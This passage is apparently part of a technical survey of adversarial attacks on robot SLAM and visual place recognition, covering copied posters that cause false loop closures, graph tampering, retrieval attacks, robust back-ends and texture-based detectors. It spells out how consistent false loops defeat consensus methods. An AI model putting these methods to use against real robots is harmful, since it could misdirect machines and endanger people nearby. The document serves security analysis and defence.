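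Their explanation of how map points affect the attack contradicts itself. They say that fewer map points produce fewer similar matches, so the loop fails to trigger, but then conclude that the success rate falls as the number of map points rises. Both effects could be real, because they reduced the number of map points partly by lowering the image resolution. That removes corners from both the whiteboard and the walls, whereas using plain walls removes only the corners that compete with the whiteboard's.

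People could notice the same board in two places. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to patch attacks in general, because the attacker has to place patterns at several points where staff work. But many buildings already contain identical objects. A safety notice or vending machine on every floor is a weaker version of the same arrangement, without an attacker.

### Altering the graph inside the detector

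Kim and colleagues change data inside the robot instead of using visible objects. They target SymbioLCD2, a loop detector that some of them had built earlier. It turns each image into a graph whose main nodes are recognised objects, such as a chair or a monitor, with nearby image features attached and distances recorded on the links. It proposes a loop closure when two graphs are similar enough.

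It measures similarity with the Weisfeiler-Lehman method. Every node receives a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours, and the software repeats this several times and compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs. One altered link changes the labels of the two nodes it joins in the first round and those of their neighbours in the second, so it matters most at a well-connected node. The attack, Adversarial-LCD, finds such nodes with eigenvector centrality, which solves

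$$A x=\lambda x$$

where $A$ records which nodes have a link and $x$ holds a score for each node. A node scores highly if its neighbours do. The attack may change up to $\beta=rn^2$ links in a graph of $n$ nodes, where $r$ is a small chosen ratio. With 50 nodes and a ratio of 1%, that is 25 links.

Kim and colleagues call the attack black-box because it has no access to the detector's parameters or training data. However, it intercepts each graph between the program that builds it and the detector, changes the graph and observes the detector's output. It uses these outputs to train a substitute model that predicts which changes will do the most damage. They report that choosing links by centrality worked better than two simpler methods, and that their substitute model beat three alternatives. These comparisons measure how well each version of the attack works against the detector, but not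 its effect on a map.

The researchers argue that small changes to a graph are a greater threat than patches because people can notice them only by inspecting the graphs. The changes are hard to notice, but an attacker who can rewrite this data has already broken into the robot's software and could probably change its position estimate more directly. The attack is also a poor model of a rearranged room. Moving a chair would change all its distances in the graph together, in a way that fits a real room, whereas links edited one by one may not match any possible arrangement.

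### Misleading compressed image retrieval

Li and Shang attack the step that retrieves the most similar stored image in systems that compress image descriptors with product quantisation to save memory. A network describes each image with 4,096 numbers. The software splits this list into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 256 stored examples, called centroids. Each piece then takes 8 bits, so the whole descriptor takes 64 bits.

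An attacker who wants to use gradients has a difficulty here. A small change to the image usually leaves the nearest centroid the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Li and Shang replace the hard choice with a probability for each centroid:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\tau\, f\cdot c_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\tau\, f\cdot c_j)}$$

Here $f$ is one piece of the descriptor, $c_k$ is centroid $k$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the best match. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can calculate which pixel changes push each piece towards wrong centroids. The attack is white-box and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

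The table shows the percentage of query images whose top result lay within 25 metres of the true position, on a dataset of 250,000 street images from Pittsburgh. The network is ResNet18, one of three tested.

| Attack | 16-bit code | 32-bit code | 64-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| One gradient step | 64.8 | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Many gradient steps | 51.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Li and Shang's hybrid attack | 36.9 | 47.1 | 54.8 |

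Longer codes are more resistant but still lose about a third of their correct results. (Li and Shang's text gives 36.9% for the 32-bit code, but that is the 16-bit figure.) Li and Shang also tested eleven published place-recognition methods by adding the disturbance to the methods' internal features. On a smaller Pittsburgh set, SALAD fell from 92.4% to 80.5% and NetVLAD from 81.9% to 60.8%, so both still found the right place for most images.

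Li and Shang's last experiment, which they call a real-world test, was a digital attack on physical robots. A wheeled robot and a drone moved outdoors, matching ten camera frames per second against 500 stored images. The researchers injected a disturbance into the software once per second, without changing anything in the scene, and the localisation error grew.

The attack is also poorly suited to creating false loops, because it pushes the query away from the correct images without choosing which image is retrieved instead. In ORB-SLAM, a retrieved image of an unrelated street would nearly always fail the geometric alignment, so the likely outcome is a missed loop. The danger is greater for the kind of system Li and Shang describe, in which a robot takes the location of the retrieved image as its own position without a geometric check.

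### The cost of stricter checks

An operator could respond to copied patterns by requiring more matches for a loop, but ORB-SLAM already rejects many true loops. Khaliq and colleagues (2023), in *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?*, found that it often misses a large fraction of them on KITTI and TUM, contrary to earlier reports.

Researchers had tended to blame candidate retrieval for missed loop closures in difficult conditions. Khaliq and colleagues replaced ORB-SLAM's retrieval with learned place recognition and recovered only some of the missing loops. They traced the main problem to geometric alignment, the step that estimates the relative pose of two matched keyframes. Standard estimators with ORB or SIFT features closed most of the missed loops but were too slow for real time. ORB-SLAM3 misses fewer loops, but its loop-closing module is still the main reason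 for the failures.

The alignment step that accepts a copied poster also rejects many real returns to the same place, because it measures how well the corners match. A sharply detailed poster seen twice from about the same distance matches very well, while a real corridor with few corners, seen from a new angle, matches badly.

If the operator doubles ORB-SLAM2's final requirement from 40 matches to 80, a poster that supplies 60 fails, but so does every true loop with 40 to 79 matches. An attacker can then use a more detailed pattern, but the real corridor still has the same few corners. Stricter match counts had a similar effect in the office building that Yu and colleagues studied, even without an attacker.

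A better pose estimator partly avoids this problem because it finds true loops without lowering the threshold. But it should align two copies of a poster just as well, so it doesn't protect against deliberate copying.

Repeated chances make the choice harder. If a place appears in $k$ keyframes and each has a probability $q$ of passing all the checks, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

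if the attempts are independent. With 20 keyframes and a 10% chance for each, the robot closes a true loop 88% of the time. If a stricter threshold halves the chance to 5%, that falls to 64%. The same formula applies to a copied pattern, so one that passes in only 5% of keyframes would still succeed 64% of the time if the robot lingered in front of it. ORB-SLAM acts on the first success and does not later re-examine a loop that it has accepted. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad viewing angle or a convincing copy lasts for many frames, which makes the outcome depend more on the place than these figures suggest.

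Switching off loop closing removes the risk of false loops but leaves drift uncorrected. Even good odometry can be off by a few metres after a kilometre. That may be acceptable for a short delivery run in a building full of identical corridors, but not for a robot that drives ten kilometres a day between shelves one metre apart.

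## What a false loop closure does to the map, and how far robust back-ends protect it

When loop closing is on, a robot relies on its back-end to withstand any false loop that passes the front-end's checks. The standard back-end treats every loop as true apart from a small error, so one false loop can bend the whole path. Robust back-ends reduce the weight of suspicious loops or discard them. They work well when false loops are inconsistent with one another, but a copied object produces false loops that are consistent with one another.

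### One false loop in a pose graph

The back-end works on a pose graph. Each node is a pose of the robot, and each edge is a measured movement between two poses. Odometry edges join successive poses, while loop-closure edges join poses that may lie far apart in time. Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, describe the task as finding the poses $x$ that minimise a cost of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_{(i,i+1)\in\mathcal{E}_o} e_{i,i+1}^{T}\,\Lambda_{i,i+1}\,e_{i,i+1}+\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}_l} e_{i,j}^{T}\,\Lambda_{i,j}\,e_{i,j}$$

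where $\mathcal{E}_o$ is the set of odometry edges and $\mathcal{E}_l$ the set of loop closures. The error $e_{i,j}$ is the difference between the movement that the estimated poses imply and the movement that the front-end measured. $\Lambda_{i,j}$ is the inverse of the measurement's covariance, so a precise measurement counts for more. Each term is a squared error measured in standard deviations.

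Suppose a robot drives along a straight corridor in four steps, and odometry measures each step as 10 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Independent errors add up as squares, so the last position is 40 metres with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4\times 0.5^2}=1$ metre. The front-end then reports a false loop saying that the robot is back at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The cheapest correction spreads evenly over the four steps, so the cost depends only on the last position $x$:

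$$F(x)=\frac{(x-40)^2}{1^2}+\frac{x^2}{0.1^2}$$

The minimum is at $x = 40/101 \approx 0.4$ metres, so the whole path shrinks to 40 centimetres and each 10-metre step to about 10 centimetres. The loop outweighs the odometry by 100 to 1 because its stated error is ten times smaller. That small error can be accurate even when the loop matches two copies of a poster in different places.

True measurements reduce the error but don't remove it. If nine true ones, each as precise as the false loop, also put the robot at 40 metres, the false loop still pulls the estimate to 36 metres. The Huber cost, which limits the pull of a single bad match in tracking, helps only partly here. With a threshold of one standard deviation, the false loop still moves the last position from 40 to 30 metres. In Olivastri and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional maps, a back-end with the Huber cost failed in every run.

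The usual trajectory error can understate such a collapse. Olivastri and colleagues explain that when a path shrinks almost to a point, alignment moves that point to the middle of the true path, so the error is limited to the average distance from the middle. In the corridor example, the last position is wrong by 39.6 metres, but the root-mean-square error after alignment is 14 metres. Strongly conflicting edges can also throw the path outwards, and then the error has no upper limit.

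### What a consistency test can catch

A back-end can compare a loop with the odometry before accepting it. In the example, the two disagree by 40 metres, and the variance of that difference is $1^2+0.1^2=1.01$. The squared normalised error is

$$\chi^2=\frac{40^2}{1.01}\approx 1{,}584$$

If both measurements were true, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the software rejects the loop.

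The test weakens as the robot drives on without a true loop. After 400 such steps, or 4 kilometres, the odometry has a standard deviation of 10 metres. A loop passes if it disagrees with the odometry by less than $1.96\times\sqrt{100.01}\approx 19.6$ metres, which is enough to accept the wrong aisle in a warehouse. This is with good odometry, whose standard deviation is only 0.25% of the distance driven. The limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, from 9.8 metres after 100 steps to 39.2 after 1,600. A loop's true error can exceed this limit because the odometry may itself be wrong. If the odometry has drifted 10 metres towards the false place, a loop can be wrong by up to about 29.6 metres and still pass.

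The choice of test also affects how large a loop error can go undetected. Olivastri and colleagues first optimise the affected part of the graph with the new loop included, then check whether every edge stays within its own limit. They warn that the solver can spread a false loop's error along the whole odometry chain. On the 400 steps above, a loop that is wrong by 390 metres changes each step by just under 0.98 metres (1.96 standard deviations), so no edge fails. They therefore give odometry ten times its normal weight during this trial optimisation. In this example, that lowers the limit on loop error from about 392 to 196 metres, which is still ten times the limit of the direct comparison.

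### Switches for suspicious loops

Sünderhauf and Protzel introduced switchable constraints in 2012. Each loop receives an extra variable $s$ between 0 and 1, which the solver adjusts together with the poses. The cost of a loop with squared normalised error $\chi^2$ becomes

$$s^2\chi^2+\Phi(1-s)^2$$

The second term is a penalty for switching the loop off. Ramezani, Mattamala and Fallon (2021) point out in *AEROS* that without it the solver would disable every loop, since that always lowers the objective. For a fixed $\chi^2$, the best switch value is $s=\Phi/(\Phi+\chi^2)$. The two terms then sum to $\Phi\chi^2/(\Phi+\chi^2)$, which never exceeds $\Phi$, however wrong the loop is. With $\Phi=1$, the objective in the corridor example is just under 1 if the solver rejects the loop and about 1,584 if it accepts it, so the last position stays at 40 metres.

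Dynamic covariance scaling, by Agarwal and colleagues, applies the same idea without the extra variables by computing each loop's weight directly from that loop's current error. Ramezani and colleagues found it 10% to 30% faster than switchable constraints. Both methods assume that odometry is reliable and weight each loop separately.

Robust back-ends can also discard true loops if the solver starts from a poor guess. Suppose the robot has returned to the start after 400 steps, but its odometry has drifted by 5 metres. Accepting the loop would add only 0.25 to the objective, because 5 metres is half a standard deviation of the accumulated odometry error, while rejecting it would add about 1. But if the solver starts at the odometry position, the loop's error there is 50 times its standard deviation, so the solver gives the loop a weight close to zero. The loop then moves the estimate by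 less than a centimetre, and the solver stops there.

Results from Lajoie and colleagues fit this explanation. They added 20 false loops to CSAIL, an indoor recording with poor odometry. Switchable constraints and dynamic covariance scaling at its recommended setting of $\Phi=1$ both gave an average error of 1.46, against 1.45 for odometry alone. Both methods had apparently rejected most of the true loops along with the false ones. With $\Phi=100$, dynamic covariance scaling reduced the error to 0.05, but the best setting varied between recordings. Ramezani and colleagues used $\Phi=1$ on the same recording and measured an error of about 4 centimetres. Their solver updates the path as measurements arrive, so it usually starts from a path that earlier loops have already corrected, which may explain the difference.

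### Starting with an easier problem

Graduated non-convexity, which Yang and colleagues proposed for robot perception in 2020, is less dependent on the starting guess. It first solves a version of the problem with only one minimum, then gradually introduces the robust cost, starting each stage from the previous answer. McGann, Rogers and Kaess (2022), in *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)*, use the cost

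$$\rho(r;\mu)=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{c^2r^2}{c^2+(r^2)^{\mu}}$$

where $r$ is a normalised error, $c$ sets the width of the region in which errors count normally, and $\mu$ rises from 0 to 1. At $\mu=0$ this is ordinary least squares. At $\mu=1$ it levels off for large errors, so a distant measurement has almost no influence.

They illustrate the process with five readings of one quantity: 0.1, −0.05, −0.1, 12 and 13. The first stage gives their average, 4.99. As $\mu$ rises, the two high readings lose their influence and the estimate moves to about 0. The method assumes that the largest group of agreeing readings is correct, so if three readings were near 12 and two near 0, the same steps would lead to about 12.

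The original version solves every stage completely and reprocesses the whole graph. In tests by Olivastri and colleagues on flat maps, this took an average of 23 seconds per new loop when half of the loops were false. riSAM takes a single solver step for each value of $\mu$ and updates only the affected part of the graph, so it can run while the robot drives. In a single run on a simulated path over a sphere with 10% false loops, its average error along the route was 2.12 metres, compared with 2.89 for graduated non-convexity, 9.22 for switchable constraints and 26.7 for the Huber cost.

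McGann and colleagues also increased the noise in the robot's measured heading from 0.05 to 2 degrees, with 50 random paths at each level. Several methods that had worked well with good odometry then broke down, including one with a fixed loss function that levels off. riSAM did best, but it still depends on settings that the user must choose. Also, once it has classed a loop as a strong outlier, that loop starts later optimisations with less influence. This saves time when errors are random, but it could make recovery harder if a group of false loops arrives first and riSAM classes the later true ones as outliers.

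AEROS, the method of Ramezani and colleagues, adjusts the shape of the cost itself. It uses a formula by Barron that includes many robust costs as special cases:

$$\rho(r,\alpha,c)=\frac{|\alpha-2|}{\alpha}\left(\left(\frac{(r/c)^2}{|\alpha-2|}+1\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 2, this becomes ordinary least squares, and lower values discount large errors more strongly. The solver estimates one $\alpha$ for all loops together with the poses. On a simulated city grid, $\alpha$ stayed close to 2 without false loops, fell to 0 with 500 and reached about −1 with 1,000. AEROS assumes that only loops can be wrong, and it still starts from the current path. On CSAIL, its error ranged from about 3 to 20 centimetres, while graduated non-convexity stayed near 1 centimetre. Ramezani and colleagues attribute this spread to variation in the estimate of $\alpha$.

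### Choosing which loops to believe together

Lajoie and colleagues model the link between neighbouring false loops in their discrete-continuous graphical model. It has continuous variables for the poses and a variable $\theta$ for each loop, which is +1 if the software accepts the loop and −1 if it rejects it. The cost of a loop, with its error again in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{1+\theta}{2}\,\chi^2+\frac{1-\theta}{2}\,\bar c$$

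The back-end minimises an objective in which each accepted loop adds its squared error and each rejected loop adds a fixed penalty $\bar c$. For each pair of related loops, such as those from consecutive frames, a further term lowers the objective if the back-end accepts both or rejects both, so strong evidence against one loop also counts against its neighbours.

Finding the best combination is intractable in general, so Lajoie and colleagues solve a relaxed problem that has a single minimum and needs no starting guess. Its solution also shows how far a result could be from the best one. On a simulated grid, they added loops in groups that were either all true or all false. Even with half the loops false, the method rejected every false loop and kept every true one. Without the terms that link neighbours, it accepted a few false loops. On CSAIL, the method's error was 0.043, the lowest of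 the methods tested. The program was slow, and its numerical limits restricted the tests to fairly small two-dimensional maps.

Mangelson and colleagues designed pairwise consistency maximisation for merging the maps of two robots. It discards loops before the optimisation begins. To compare two loops between robots A and B, the software follows the first loop from A to B, B's odometry to the second loop, that loop back to A, and A's odometry to the starting point. If both loops are true, this route should close to within the expected error. The software records which pairs pass, then looks for the largest set of loops in which every pair passes. The method needs no starting guess for the offset between the maps, but it relies on the odometry between loops. In McGann and colleagues' tests, it was one of the methods that broke down when odometry was poor. They suspect the cause is the simplifications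 that keep the calculation manageable.

TACO also keeps a set of loops that agree with each other, but builds it as the robot drives. After the trial optimisation described above, it adds a loop only if every edge passes. Once ten loops have accumulated, it re-examines them with switchable constraints and removes any whose switch ends below 0.9. This second check is important because there are few others to check the first loops against when they are added. Olivastri and colleagues assume that odometry contains no outliers and that most loops are true. The posters and projected pictures described earlier can violate the first assumption because they also disturb odometry.

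The table gives the share of runs in Olivastri and colleagues' tests that ended with a trajectory error below 0.75 metres. The true loops in the three-dimensional recordings came from ORB-SLAM3, and the false loops joined randomly chosen poses.

| Method | 2D maps, 10% false | 2D maps, 50% false | 2D maps, 90% false | 3D maps, 10% false | 3D maps, 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100% | 95.0% | 86.6% | 100% | 96.6% |
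| Dynamic covariance scaling | 100% | 92.5% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduated non-convexity | 100% | 92.5% | 63.3% | 100% | 43.3% |
| TACO | 100% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 96.6% | 83.3% |

TACO's main advantage is speed, at about 45 milliseconds per loop on 2D maps. The abstract gives a success rate above 90% on these maps with up to 50% false loops, but the detailed results include 87.5% at both 30% and 40%. The tests used four 2D recordings for up to 50% false loops and three of the four for higher shares.

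Switchable constraints did well in these tests but badly in those of McGann and colleagues. They explain that their incremental version initially assumes each new loop is true, which gives the loop too much influence over a path that has already settled. An operator cannot judge a robust back-end by its name alone, because the solver and the order in which loops arrive also affect the result.

### Twelve false loops that agree against eight true ones

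Random false loops are easy to reject by consensus, even when there are many of them, because they rarely agree with each other. Suppose 8 true loops agree on one alignment and 72 false ones are scattered at random over a 100 by 100 metre map. The chance that two random loops agree to within a metre is about 1 in 3,200. The 72 false loops form 2,556 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair agrees. The largest group of agreeing false loops probably contains only one or two loops, so the 8 true loops form the largest group even though 90% of all loops are false.

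Now suppose there are only 12 false loops but they are consistent with one another, as they would be if a robot closed loops on several views of a poster copied into two places. The Perceptual Aliasing++ attack exploits this consistency. Pairwise consistency maximisation keeps the largest set of mutually consistent loops, so it keeps the 12 false loops and discards the 8 true ones.

The other methods weigh the loops against the odometry, which can still save the map. Suppose odometry puts the robot in the right place after 400 steps, and the false loops place it $D$ metres away. In the model of Lajoie and colleagues, believing the true loops costs $12\bar c$, since the software must reject 12 loops. Believing the false ones costs $8\bar c$ for the rejected true loops plus $D^2/100$ for the strained odometry. The false loops win if

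$$\frac{D^2}{100}<4\bar c$$

With $\bar c=3.84$, accepting the whole group of false loops gives the lowest cost up to about 39 metres, twice the 19.6 metres at which a single loop fails the direct comparison with odometry. After four steps the limit is about 4 metres. Within these limits, even a solver that always finds the lowest cost returns the false map. The terms linking neighbours don't help, since they lower the cost equally whether the solver accepts or rejects the whole group.

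With switchable constraints, where each rejected loop adds at most $\Phi$ to the objective, the same calculation gives a limit of 20 metres for $\Phi=1$. The actual result may depend on whether the 8 true loops or the false ones arrive first, because the solver may stay near the position that the first loops support. In AEROS, the true loops would produce the large errors once the path had moved to the false position, so a lower $\alpha$ would reduce their weight.

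In TACO, 10 false loops from one poster could fill a batch for re-examination. They would be consistent with one another, and only the odometry and any earlier loops in the affected part of the map would be evidence against them. Once they passed, TACO would treat them as trusted connections when checking later batches.

The published tests differ in how closely they match this case.

| Tests | Source of the false measurements | Agreement among them |
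|---|---|---|
| TACO | loops between random poses, 10% to 90% of all loops | only by chance |
| riSAM | loops between random poses | only by chance |
| AEROS, standard datasets | random loops, 10% to 50% | only by chance |
| AEROS, handheld recording | views that look alike | not measured |
| Discrete-continuous model | random groups, up to 50% of all loops | within each group |
| Falsified rover data (below) | one or two rovers that report a false path | complete, by design |

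The handheld recording of Ramezani and colleagues is the closest to natural perceptual aliasing. On a route through a college quadrangle and a garden, they loosened the visual search for loops and added the rejected candidates to the graph as false loops. AEROS had the lowest error. But their standard for true loops was strict, and they say some rejected candidates were not entirely wrong. They suggest that AEROS did well partly because it could use these partly correct loops, so the test is weak evidence about completely false loops.

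Lajoie and colleagues tested false loops whose errors were correlated within groups, but the groups did not all support the same false position. Their tests on real recordings had 20 false loops and at least 128 true ones. The type of error can also change which method looks best. RRR, which groups loops by time and tests whether the groups agree, was the most accurate method in the simulated tests with grouped errors. In Olivastri and colleagues' tests with random errors, it succeeded on flat maps in 40% of runs with 10% false loops and in none with 50%. Parameter settings also differed, so grouping may not be the only reason the results changed.

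### When no odometry connects two maps

Several robots can share one map by finding places that more than one of them has seen. Each robot's odometry measures its own movement, not its distance to other robots. When the starting positions are unknown, the paths can be aligned in infinitely many ways, as Lajoie, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*. The links between the robots are then the only evidence of how their paths align.

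The first link between the two robots' maps therefore always fits. The back-end can shift the second robot's whole map to match any offset, so a consistency test gives zero error even if the link is false. A second link can contradict the first, but a copied poster produces false links that agree with each other. In the example with 12 false links and 8 true ones, the 39-metre limit no longer applies because no odometry connects the two maps. The back-end will keep three false links that agree over two true ones, even if the false links put the second robot in the wrong building. If the robots' starting positions were known, the back-end could check the links against them.

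A single robot is in the same situation when ORB-SLAM3 loses tracking and starts a new map. No measured movement connects the new map to the old one, so the first match that merges them is as unconstrained as the first link between two robots. An attacker could combine a forced loss of tracking with a copied object, although none of the attack studies described so far tested this combination.

One response is to refuse links from ambiguous places. *DARE-SLAM* (Ebadi, Palieri and colleagues, 2020) maps mines and tunnels with laser scanners. It measures how well the shape of the surroundings determines the robot's position, and leaves poorly determined areas out of the search for loops. This can exclude a smooth tunnel that looks the same for many metres. It would not exclude two identical rooms if the shape of each determines the robot's position within it. The method also does not use camera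 images to find loops.

### Deliberately falsified pose graphs

*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (Holden, Dayoub and colleagues, October 2026) tests robust back-ends against deliberately falsified measurements. It considers rovers from different companies and countries that work near one another on the Moon, where one operator might report a false path to hide that its rover entered a restricted zone. Holden and colleagues call such a rover Byzantine, a computing term for a participant that may send misleading information. The false data are the rover's reported positions and its sightings of other rovers, not camera loop closures.

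The simulation had five rovers, one or two of which were false. Each false rover reported measurements that fitted its invented path, and when there were two, they also reported measurements that supported each other's paths. The honest rovers reported where they actually saw the others. The table shows the share of false measurements that each method rejected.

| Method | Sightings include | One false rover | Two false rovers |
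|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated non-convexity | distance and direction | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Graduated non-convexity | direction only | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Pairwise consistency maximisation | distance, direction and orientation | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Holden and colleagues' method | distance and direction | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Holden and colleagues' method | direction only | 83.3% | 64.6% |

The robust back-ends also rejected many genuine measurements. With one false rover and sightings that included distance, only about 20% of the measurements that graduated non-convexity rejected were false. In Holden and colleagues' example, accepting a false rover's four measurements requires rejecting only two genuine ones, so a method that keeps as many measurements as possible will keep the false ones. Pairwise consistency maximisation has an additional weakness here because it always accepts the reported positions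 and rejects only the sightings that conflict with them.

Their own method judges rovers instead of single measurements. For each possible group of trustworthy rovers, it calculates how likely honest rovers would be to produce errors as large as those in the group's sightings of one another ($p_I$). It does the same for the sightings between the group and the remaining rovers ($p_B$), and then chooses the group with the highest score:

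$$q=\log p_I-\log p_B$$

In a good group, the rovers' reports agree with one another and conflict strongly with those of the other rovers. If $p_I$ is 0.5 and $p_B$ is one in a million, $q$ is about 13. The software then discards everything the other rovers reported and reconstructs their paths from the trusted rovers' sightings and a loose assumption that the other rovers moved smoothly.

This approach still needs an honest majority. If two of five rovers collude, the honest three and the false two are each internally consistent, and the sightings between the groups do not show which one to trust. Holden and colleagues assume that no more than half of the rovers are false, which favours the honest three. They also used idealised data, generating the measurements by adding random noise to known paths. In a test based on the recorded paths of three real rovers, theirs was the only method that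 clearly showed one rover entering a forbidden zone, but the test covered one scenario and the sightings were again simulated.

These results apply only partly to camera loops. In a tampered building, the robot reports its measurements faithfully, but an object on the wall misleads it. A comparable defence would have to recognise that 12 loops came from the same poster and count them as one piece of evidence. Eight true loops from eight different places would then outweigh the poster's 12, but eight true loops from a single doorway would also count as one.

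## Detecting a tampered scene

A back-end receives only measurements, so it cannot detect that twelve loops came from one poster. Software that examines the images might notice the poster, and other sensors might contradict the false motion estimate it causes. Because most scenes are untampered, even a small false-alarm rate in either check can produce far more false alarms than true detections.

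### Flagging unusual texture

Chen and colleagues designed a defence against their own AoR posters. It starts by converting each frame into a texture image using the Weber local descriptor, which compares the brightness $x_c$ of each pixel with that of its $P$ neighbours:

$$\xi(x_c)=\arctan\left(\sum_{i=0}^{P-1}\frac{x_i-x_c}{x_c}\right)$$

Dividing by $x_c$, the brightness of the central pixel, makes the comparison relative. If all eight neighbours are 10 levels brighter, the result is 58 degrees for a central brightness of 50 and 22 degrees for 200. A second value records the direction of the change. A poster full of small dots has denser texture than the wall around it, so it stands out in the texture image even if people would not notice it in the original. The software saves time by searching mainly in likely places such as roadsides and buildings, so it could miss a pattern elsewhere.

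A variational autoencoder then looks for unusual texture. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Its training minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Reg}$$

where $x_i$ is now a whole texture image, $\hat x_i$ is the rebuilt version, $m$ is the number of frames, and the second term keeps the compressed numbers within a regular range. A network trained on ordinary textures rebuilds them well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between the texture image and its reconstruction therefore suggests a patch.

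When the network flags a scene, the software alerts the user and changes how it estimates the pose. The new cost of a match is

$$\left(\frac{r_j}{\mu}\right)^2\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\mu}{r_j}\right)^2E\right)$$

where $E$ is the squared reprojection error, $r_j$ is the reliability of the feature and $\mu$ is a setting. Low reliability limits how much a match can add to the cost. Take the earlier example of 120 correct matches and 150 false ones that agree on a shift of 10 pixels, with $\mu=1$. If all matches have a reliability of 1, the true position costs 692 and the false one 554, so the false one wins. If the poster's features have a reliability of 0.1, the true position costs only 14 and wins easily.

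The defence works only if reliability is lower for features in dense clusters. Chen and colleagues write that reliability rises with the density of the surrounding features, but also that features from sparser regions gain influence. Only the second statement fits the purpose of the defence, so the first is probably a slip.

The table shows their results for ORB-SLAM3, with errors in metres. The errors without posters come from their main attack tests.

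| Scene | No posters | Posters | Posters, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, car | 9.92 | 17.37 | 10.24 |
| Parking garage, car | 7.55 | 13.30 | 7.02 |
| Corridor, robot | 1.52 | 7.64 | 4.77 |
| Library, robot | 2.59 | 10.31 | 5.79 |
| KITTI recording | 3.37 | 14.50 | 4.15 |
| RobotCar recording | 8.11 | 15.24 | 8.59 |
| 4Seasons recording, countryside | 3.22 | 11.59 | 3.67 |
| Complex Urban recording | 9.30 | 31.05 | 12.89 |
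| 4Seasons recording, garage | 1.60 | 8.37 | 2.02 |

On the public recordings, the defence removed 83% to 95% of the error the posters had added. In the corridor and the library, it removed only about half, and the error was still two to three times the clean error. These plain indoor scenes may have too few other features to replace the ones on the poster. None of the five SLAM systems lost tracking with the defence running, although several had without it.

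For pl-SVO on the 4Seasons garage recording, the error was unexpectedly lower with posters and the defence (10.02 metres) than without any posters (14.75 metres). The defence may improve tracking in general, or the errors may vary a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues say that the defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's error on Complex Urban by a factor of more than three, but their figures give 2.4.

### How many alarms would be real

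Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 100 real driving scenes, 38 with an attack and 62 without. The clean scenes included ordinary billboards and pedestrians. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 attacks and raised no false alarms.

Sixty-two clean scenes are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the detector has a false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that it stays silent in all 62 is $(1-f)^{62}$. This chance is still about 5% when

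$$f\approx\frac{3}{62}\approx 4.8\%$$

so the test is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. Suppose a robot passes through 10,000 scenes and an attacker has altered one of them. At that rate, the detector would raise some 480 false alarms and at most one real one, so about one alarm in 500 would be real. A robot that passes 200 scenes a day would raise about ten false alarms daily.

The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower, but a tester would need about 30,000 clean scenes without a false alarm to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the robot in this example could have about one false alarm for each correct alarm. Two misses in 38 is a miss rate of about 5%, but by the same reasoning the true rate could be as high as 16%.

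These calculations treat scenes as independent, but a billboard that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it on every pass. On a fixed route, an operator could inspect each place that triggers the detector once and exempt it from alarms. An attacker could then use an exempted billboard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues admit that an attacker could design patches to avoid their detector, for example by using machine learning to imitate ordinary textures more closely. They suggest that the defence could keep learning from new attacks, but they did not test it against such patches. Other attacks might avoid the detector without being designed to. The white paper that blocked a robot's view in Xu and colleagues' relocalisation test adds no dense texture, and a copied noticeboard can look ordinary.

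### Changing the robot's behaviour after an alarm

A detector that makes many mistakes can still be useful if the robot responds to several alarms together. Malone, Claxton and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*. They first measured how tampering affects place recognition, using four ways of replacing part of an image's descriptor:

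- Flat: the same random value in every chosen position.
- Random: a different random value in each position.
- Query: values copied from an image that the robot took earlier.
- Reference: values copied from a random image in the stored map.

Each of the four kinds of attack altered either scattered positions in the descriptor or one continuous block, which makes eight attacks. The choice between the two made no substantial difference. The flat and random attacks did little harm, because random changes to a very long descriptor barely affect its distance from the stored ones. Copying from earlier images did about as much harm or slightly more. Copying from the stored map caused by far the largest errors because it moved the descriptor towards that of a different place. The effect was stronger in an office than on a campus, probably because the office already had similar-looking corridors.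 Errors rose sharply when an attack altered between 40% and 50% of the descriptor.

In the navigation experiment, the robot faced these attacks while choosing its speed. The researchers divided each route into zones and randomly assigned each zone a safe speed, either fast or slow. Each image had a 10% chance of being attacked at the safe speed and a 70% chance at the other. Each attack altered between 10% and 50% of the descriptor. The robot had no information about the zones or safe speeds. After ten detected attacks, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms.

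The researchers simulated a detector instead of building one, drawing alarms at random with a chosen true-positive rate (the share of attacked images flagged) and false-positive rate (the share of clean images flagged). The table gives the mean along-track error (the error in position along the route), averaged over 100 random arrangements of the zones.

| Place | Recognition method | No detector | 50% true, 50% false positives | 75% true, 25% false positives | 95% true, 5% false positives |
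|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | AP-GeM | 0.83 m | 0.84 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m |
| Office | NetVLAD | 1.35 m | 1.40 m | 0.69 m | 0.49 m |
| Office | SALAD | 0.60 m | 0.57 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m |
| Campus | AP-GeM | 1.03 m | 1.01 m | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |
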